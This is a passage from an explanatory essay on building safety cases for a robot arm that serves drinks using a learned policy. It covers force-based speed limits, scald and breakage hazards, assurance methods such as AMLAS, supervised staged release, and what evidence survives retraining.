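| Few data | A monitor that halts the arm in unfamiliar scenes | Dangerous scenes look unfamiliar to the monitor | A confident mistake in a familiar scene |
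| Open-ended variation | A fixed table, lamp, tray and set of cups | The owner keeps to that setup | People still vary |
| Hidden state | A sensor for it, or treating every case as the worst one | The sensor works on the objects in use, or the arm is still useful at its most cautious | Scalding tea in an insulated mug |
| Too few trials | Supervised release in stages | The supervisor reacts in time, and early sites resemble later ones | A rare failure happens first to a customer |

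Some of these assumptions are much easier to check than others. A technician can measure the arm's top speed in a few minutes, but no measurement shows that a list of hazards is complete.

### Start with what holds whatever the policy does

This difference suggests a rule for choosing. Deal with each hazard using the measure that depends least on the policy, and go further down the list only for the risk that remains:

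1. Limits that hold whatever the policy commands, such as low speed, low mass, weak motors, a physical barrier or a simpler place of use.
2. Filters on hazards that a sensor can measure, such as the distance to a hand.
3. Runtime monitors.
4. Statistics on the policy's own behaviour.

Filters come before monitors because a filter enforces a stated condition, while a monitor only estimates whether a failure is likely. The monitors described earlier also missed many failures or interrupted many good runs.

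Machine designers already follow a similar order. DGUV's *Industrial robots*, guidance from Germany's accident insurers, tells them to remove hazards by design first, then add safeguards, and use warnings only for the hazards that remain. In an early edition of its general machinery standard, ISO (2003) explained that design measures are likely to remain effective, whereas guards may fail, people may bypass them, and users may ignore instructions. Design measures have a further advantage with a learned policy, because physical limits such as weak motors do not change when the company retrains the network.

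### When the order changes

The rule works only if a robot gets safer as it slows or stops. An arm that stops while holding a full cup above someone's lap is still unsafe, and so is a two-legged robot that loses power and falls. Kehler (2025) writes in *Statistical Runtime Verification for Geometric Motion Planning* that responding too little in an operating room can spoil the outcome.

In such cases the designer needs a safe way to continue before adding anything that triggers a stop. For the arm, this could be a fixed routine, separate from the policy, that lowers the cup to the table and lets go. The routine has to find a clear spot on the table, so even the most basic protection needs a sensor.

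Moving slowly can also increase exposure. An arm carrying a hot cup at 0.05 metres a second takes five times as long as it would at full speed, so somebody has more time to bump it. If bumps cause most of the spills, the slower arm is more dangerous.

Kehler observes that an overly cautious robot in a busy kitchen may stall or block people's work. Staff then have a reason to override its limits, so a looser limit that they leave in place might prevent more injuries than a strict one.

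### A safety case for the arm

Suppose the company writes a safety case for the version of the product it controls best, with its own table, lamp, tray, plastic cups and fixed camera. The top claim is that the arm is acceptably safe for an adult sitting at the table, once an installer has checked the setup. Someone has to decide what "acceptably" means, for example fewer than one injury in a million runs. Three claims support the top one, that the arm doesn't injure people by striking them, by scalding them or by cutting them.

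The claim about strikes doesn't depend on the policy. ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for collaborative robots, limits the force on each part of the body. For the back of the non-dominant hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the limits as 280 newtons in the first half-second of contact and 140 newtons after that. The specification allows engineers to calculate the robot's effective mass by adding half the mass of its moving parts to the full mass of its load. With 9.2 kilograms of moving parts and a 0.4-kilogram cup, the effective mass is the 5 kilograms assumed earlier.

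*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) describes how to turn a force limit into a speed limit. In the spring model used earlier, the highest permitted speed is

$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\,\mu}}$$

where $F_{\max}$ is the force limit, $k$ is the stiffness of the hand and $\mu$ is the combined mass from the earlier formula. If the table stops the hand from recoiling, $\mu$ rises from about 0.54 kilograms to the robot's full 5.

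| Force limit | Hand can recoil | Hand pinned against the table |
|---|---|---|
| 280 N, first half-second | 1.40 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
| 140 N, afterwards | 0.70 m/s | 0.23 m/s |

The arm's usual speed of 0.25 metres a second is slightly above the lowest of these speeds. Whether that matters depends on how an engineer interprets the specification. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper named after the specification, notes that the definitions classify contacts both by whether the body part can recoil and by how long the force lasts, and that the interpretation affects the risk assessment. The company can avoid the question by capping the speed at 0.22 metres a second. Moving a cup half a metre then takes 2.3 seconds instead of 2. The company also has to cap the motors' steady push below 140 newtons, because the motors could keep pressing on a pinned hand.

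Reducing speed works better than reducing mass. Halving the speed halves the force in both columns. Halving the arm's effective mass reduces the force on a pinned hand by 29%, but on a free hand by only 5%, because the hand is already much lighter than the arm. The speed cap also has to apply before contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that robots that stop after detecting a collision react too late to reduce the first force peak by much.

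The evidence for this claim is the calculation, force measurements on the finished arm, and the rating of the safety function that enforces the cap. The argument also depends on the quality of the data on the human body. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 are preliminary because they rest on unverified data from a literature survey. Limits for a hand also don't apply to an eye, and a person who bends to pick up a napkin may put her face where the company expected a hand.

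### Hot drinks and broken glass

An arm moving at 0.22 metres a second can scald someone by tipping hot tea into their lap without exceeding any impact limit.

The company can still prevent some spills without trusting the policy. Joint sensors give the gripper's angle, so a filter can keep a held cup upright without using a camera. Another rule can keep a loaded gripper closed until it is over the tray. Neither rule covers a cup that slips, or a second cup that the gripper knocks over on its way to the first. Because the gripper has to touch cups, no force limit can prevent every knock and still allow every grasp. For those spills, the company would need evidence about the policy or about a filter that recognises cups, and no available evidence about either supports a rate as low as one scald in a million runs.

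The argument therefore fails unless the company changes the task or the sensors. It could use spill-proof lids, serve only cold drinks, or have the arm wait until the person has left the table. It could also add a thermal camera. In *Safe-Night VLA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a robot two identical bottles, one at about 60 °C and the other at about 20 °C, and asked it to pick up either the hot one or the cold one. With colour images alone, it succeeded in 32% of 50 trials. A policy that also received thermal images succeeded in 78%, and in 86% with a filter against collisions.

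When Yu and colleagues darkened the colour image, the unfiltered thermal policy's success fell from 78% to 10%, although the thermal image hadn't changed. This is another reason to connect a heat sensor to a fixed rule instead of to the policy. The rule could be to refuse any cup with a surface above 40 °C. This would need calibrated temperatures, whereas the experiment used colours that showed only relative temperature. The safety argument would still not cover an insulated mug, because its surface can be cool when the drink inside is hot.

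The company first has to decide which breakages count as harm. The general machinery standard from ISO (2010) doesn't cover risks to property or domestic animals, so under that standard a smashed cup matters only if it could hurt someone. Capping grip force doesn't solve the problem because, as the friction example showed, a grip firm enough for a wet cup might break a thin glass. Plastic cups remove this conflict, and the company can test them by dropping them from table height and squeezing them at full motor force. But if somebody brings her own wine glass, the only protection left is a line in the manual, which is the weakest kind of measure.

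### Methods for larger arguments

A full safety case has many more claims, and engineers need a systematic way to find them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the University of York's method for learned components. The method has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers fill in a template for part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a system that brakes a car for pedestrians, and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

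AMLAS takes safety requirements for the whole system as an input, including a level of acceptable risk, but demonstrations supply neither the requirements nor that level. SACE, a separate eight-stage method from York, covers the whole system in its environment, but people still have to decide which risks they will accept. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE as sitting above AMLAS.

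The second stage of AMLAS turns each requirement into something engineers can check in the network's output. In one example, a requirement to identify pedestrians becomes a rule that the box drawn around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than necessary. Such a rule is hard to write for joint targets, because their safety depends on the situation. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) note in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* that developers typically replace detailed specifications with representative data sets. Hawkins and colleagues warn that this is a serious problem for rare events such as accidents.

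They also ask whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The arm's 200 recordings are relevant if the team made them at the company's own table. They are poorly balanced because few show a hand near the gripper. Accuracy is harder to judge. Training treats the recorded action as correct, even if the demonstrator chose it because she knew how hot the tea was.

AMLAS focuses mainly on offline supervised learning, particularly classification. Behaviour cloning is also supervised learning, but a cloned policy, unlike a classifier, affects its own later inputs. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, where the policy also affects its later inputs. The paper uses a delivery vehicle as its example and leaves a demonstration on a physical robot to future work.

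Robots that follow spoken or written instructions must also refuse dangerous ones. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides two argument templates for cars controlled by vision-language-action policies, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Analysts list driving situations, such as overtaking or reversing, and work out what could happen if the car followed an instruction in each. Yu and colleagues tried this on SimLingo, a driving system that runs in a simulator.

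To use the templates, someone must be able to label each instruction as safe or dangerous in its context. "Clear the table" may become dangerous when someone lifts a cup, and nobody can list all such moments in advance. The 200 demonstrations don't help, because none shows the arm refusing an instruction. The templates also don't supply the evidence, so a completed diagram can still rest on weak tests.

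### Supervision and staged release

Human supervision can compensate for limited testing. VTT, a Finnish research institute, quotes an ISO definition that includes supervision among the protective measures users can take. How well it works depends on how often the robot fails. Rachman, Lemon and Brady point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* (2026) that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. Over an eight-hour shift, that is about one every five minutes, often enough to keep a supervisor alert. A home robot arm with one hazardous failure in 1,000 runs can go months between failures, and the supervisor may stop paying attention in that time. Hawkins and colleagues tell designers to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

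The supervisor also needs time to act. If pressing the stop button takes one second, the arm travels 22 centimetres before it starts braking. The supervisor may have time to stop the arm from carrying a cup towards someone's lap, but not to prevent a spill once the cup is tipping.

A company can release the arm in stages so that the first failures do the least harm. The arm could start with cold water, then lukewarm tea, and handle hot tea only under supervision. Without a heat sensor, the policy gets nearly the same images from hot and cold cups, so the cold-water runs also provide evidence about hot tea. Suppose the arm spills water three times in 3,000 runs. The 95% upper bound on its spill rate is then about 0.26%. If one cup in ten will be hot, the upper bound on hot spills is about one in 3,900 runs. This assumes that people behave the same way around hot cups, which the company has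 to check in the later stages.

Regulators can support gradual release. *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots* (Strawn and Sokol, 2023) describes licensing, in which an agency assesses a technology before people use it, and sandboxes, in which a regulator permits supervised use with some protection from enforcement. A sandbox could let the company collect the evidence it would need for a licence.

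### What retraining cancels

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to go through the deployment stage again for every update. The company should decide before the first sale which evidence still applies to a new network:

- The force measurements and speed cap remain valid unless the gripper, load or brakes change.
- The filter remains valid, but the team has to check how often the new policy relies on it.
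- The monitor needs new calibration runs.
- The count of clean test runs goes back to zero.

A change to the instructions should also trigger a reassessment, even if the weights stay the same. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four policies on 97 simulated tasks, each containing a hazard. When the instruction also described the hazard or the necessary precaution, the average success rate fell from 34% to 22%, and in the 40 tasks that tested for unsafe motion or contact, the share of runs with a violation rose from 68% to 78%.

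### Should certification cover the policy?

People who would certify only the machine around the policy can argue that evidence about the policy is weak and no longer applies once the policy is retrained. If certifiers counted that evidence, makers would want to use good test scores to justify higher speed limits, and a few hundred test runs would replace a measured limit on force. When a hazard depends on context, the company can often change the task so that the context no longer matters, as it does by using lids and plastic cups.

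The opposing view is that many hazards can't be handled this way without making the robot useless. Strawn and Sokol favour regulation that looks at the specific context, supported by tools such as statistical guarantees for learned systems. The best evidence for this view comes from Luo and colleagues. In one of their tasks, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate, but a bottle is standing on the can. Limiting impact force wouldn't prevent an accident here, because the bottle falls if the policy moves the can first, even if the arm moves gently and never touches a person.

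Across all tasks, about 71% of successful runs violated a safety condition. Adding a general request to act safely lowered this only to 70%, and with the specific warning it was 73%. In tasks like the one with the can, where the robot had to make the scene safe before moving the target, each policy violated the condition in 88–96% of runs under the ordinary instruction. These rates don't show how dangerous the policies would be in a home, because Luo and colleagues deliberately gave every task a direct but unsafe solution, and a falling bottle often hurts nobody. But they do show that a policy can complete its task while missing an obvious hazard, and a certificate for the arm's speed and force doesn't address this.

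Both sides could accept using tests only to reject policies. A 71% violation rate is a good reason to keep a policy away from hot drinks. A perfect score would be much weaker evidence that the policy is safe. Luo and colleagues ran each policy 30 times per task, or 2,910 times for each version of the instructions. But repeating a task adds little evidence about other tasks, so it is safer to treat the sample size as 97 tasks. Even if those tasks were a random sample of real ones, a result with no violations would leave an upper bound of about 3% on the share of tasks with a violation. A certifier could therefore refuse a policy that fails the tests, but never raise the arm's speed limit because a policy passed them. The tests would still miss any hazard that nobody thought to include.
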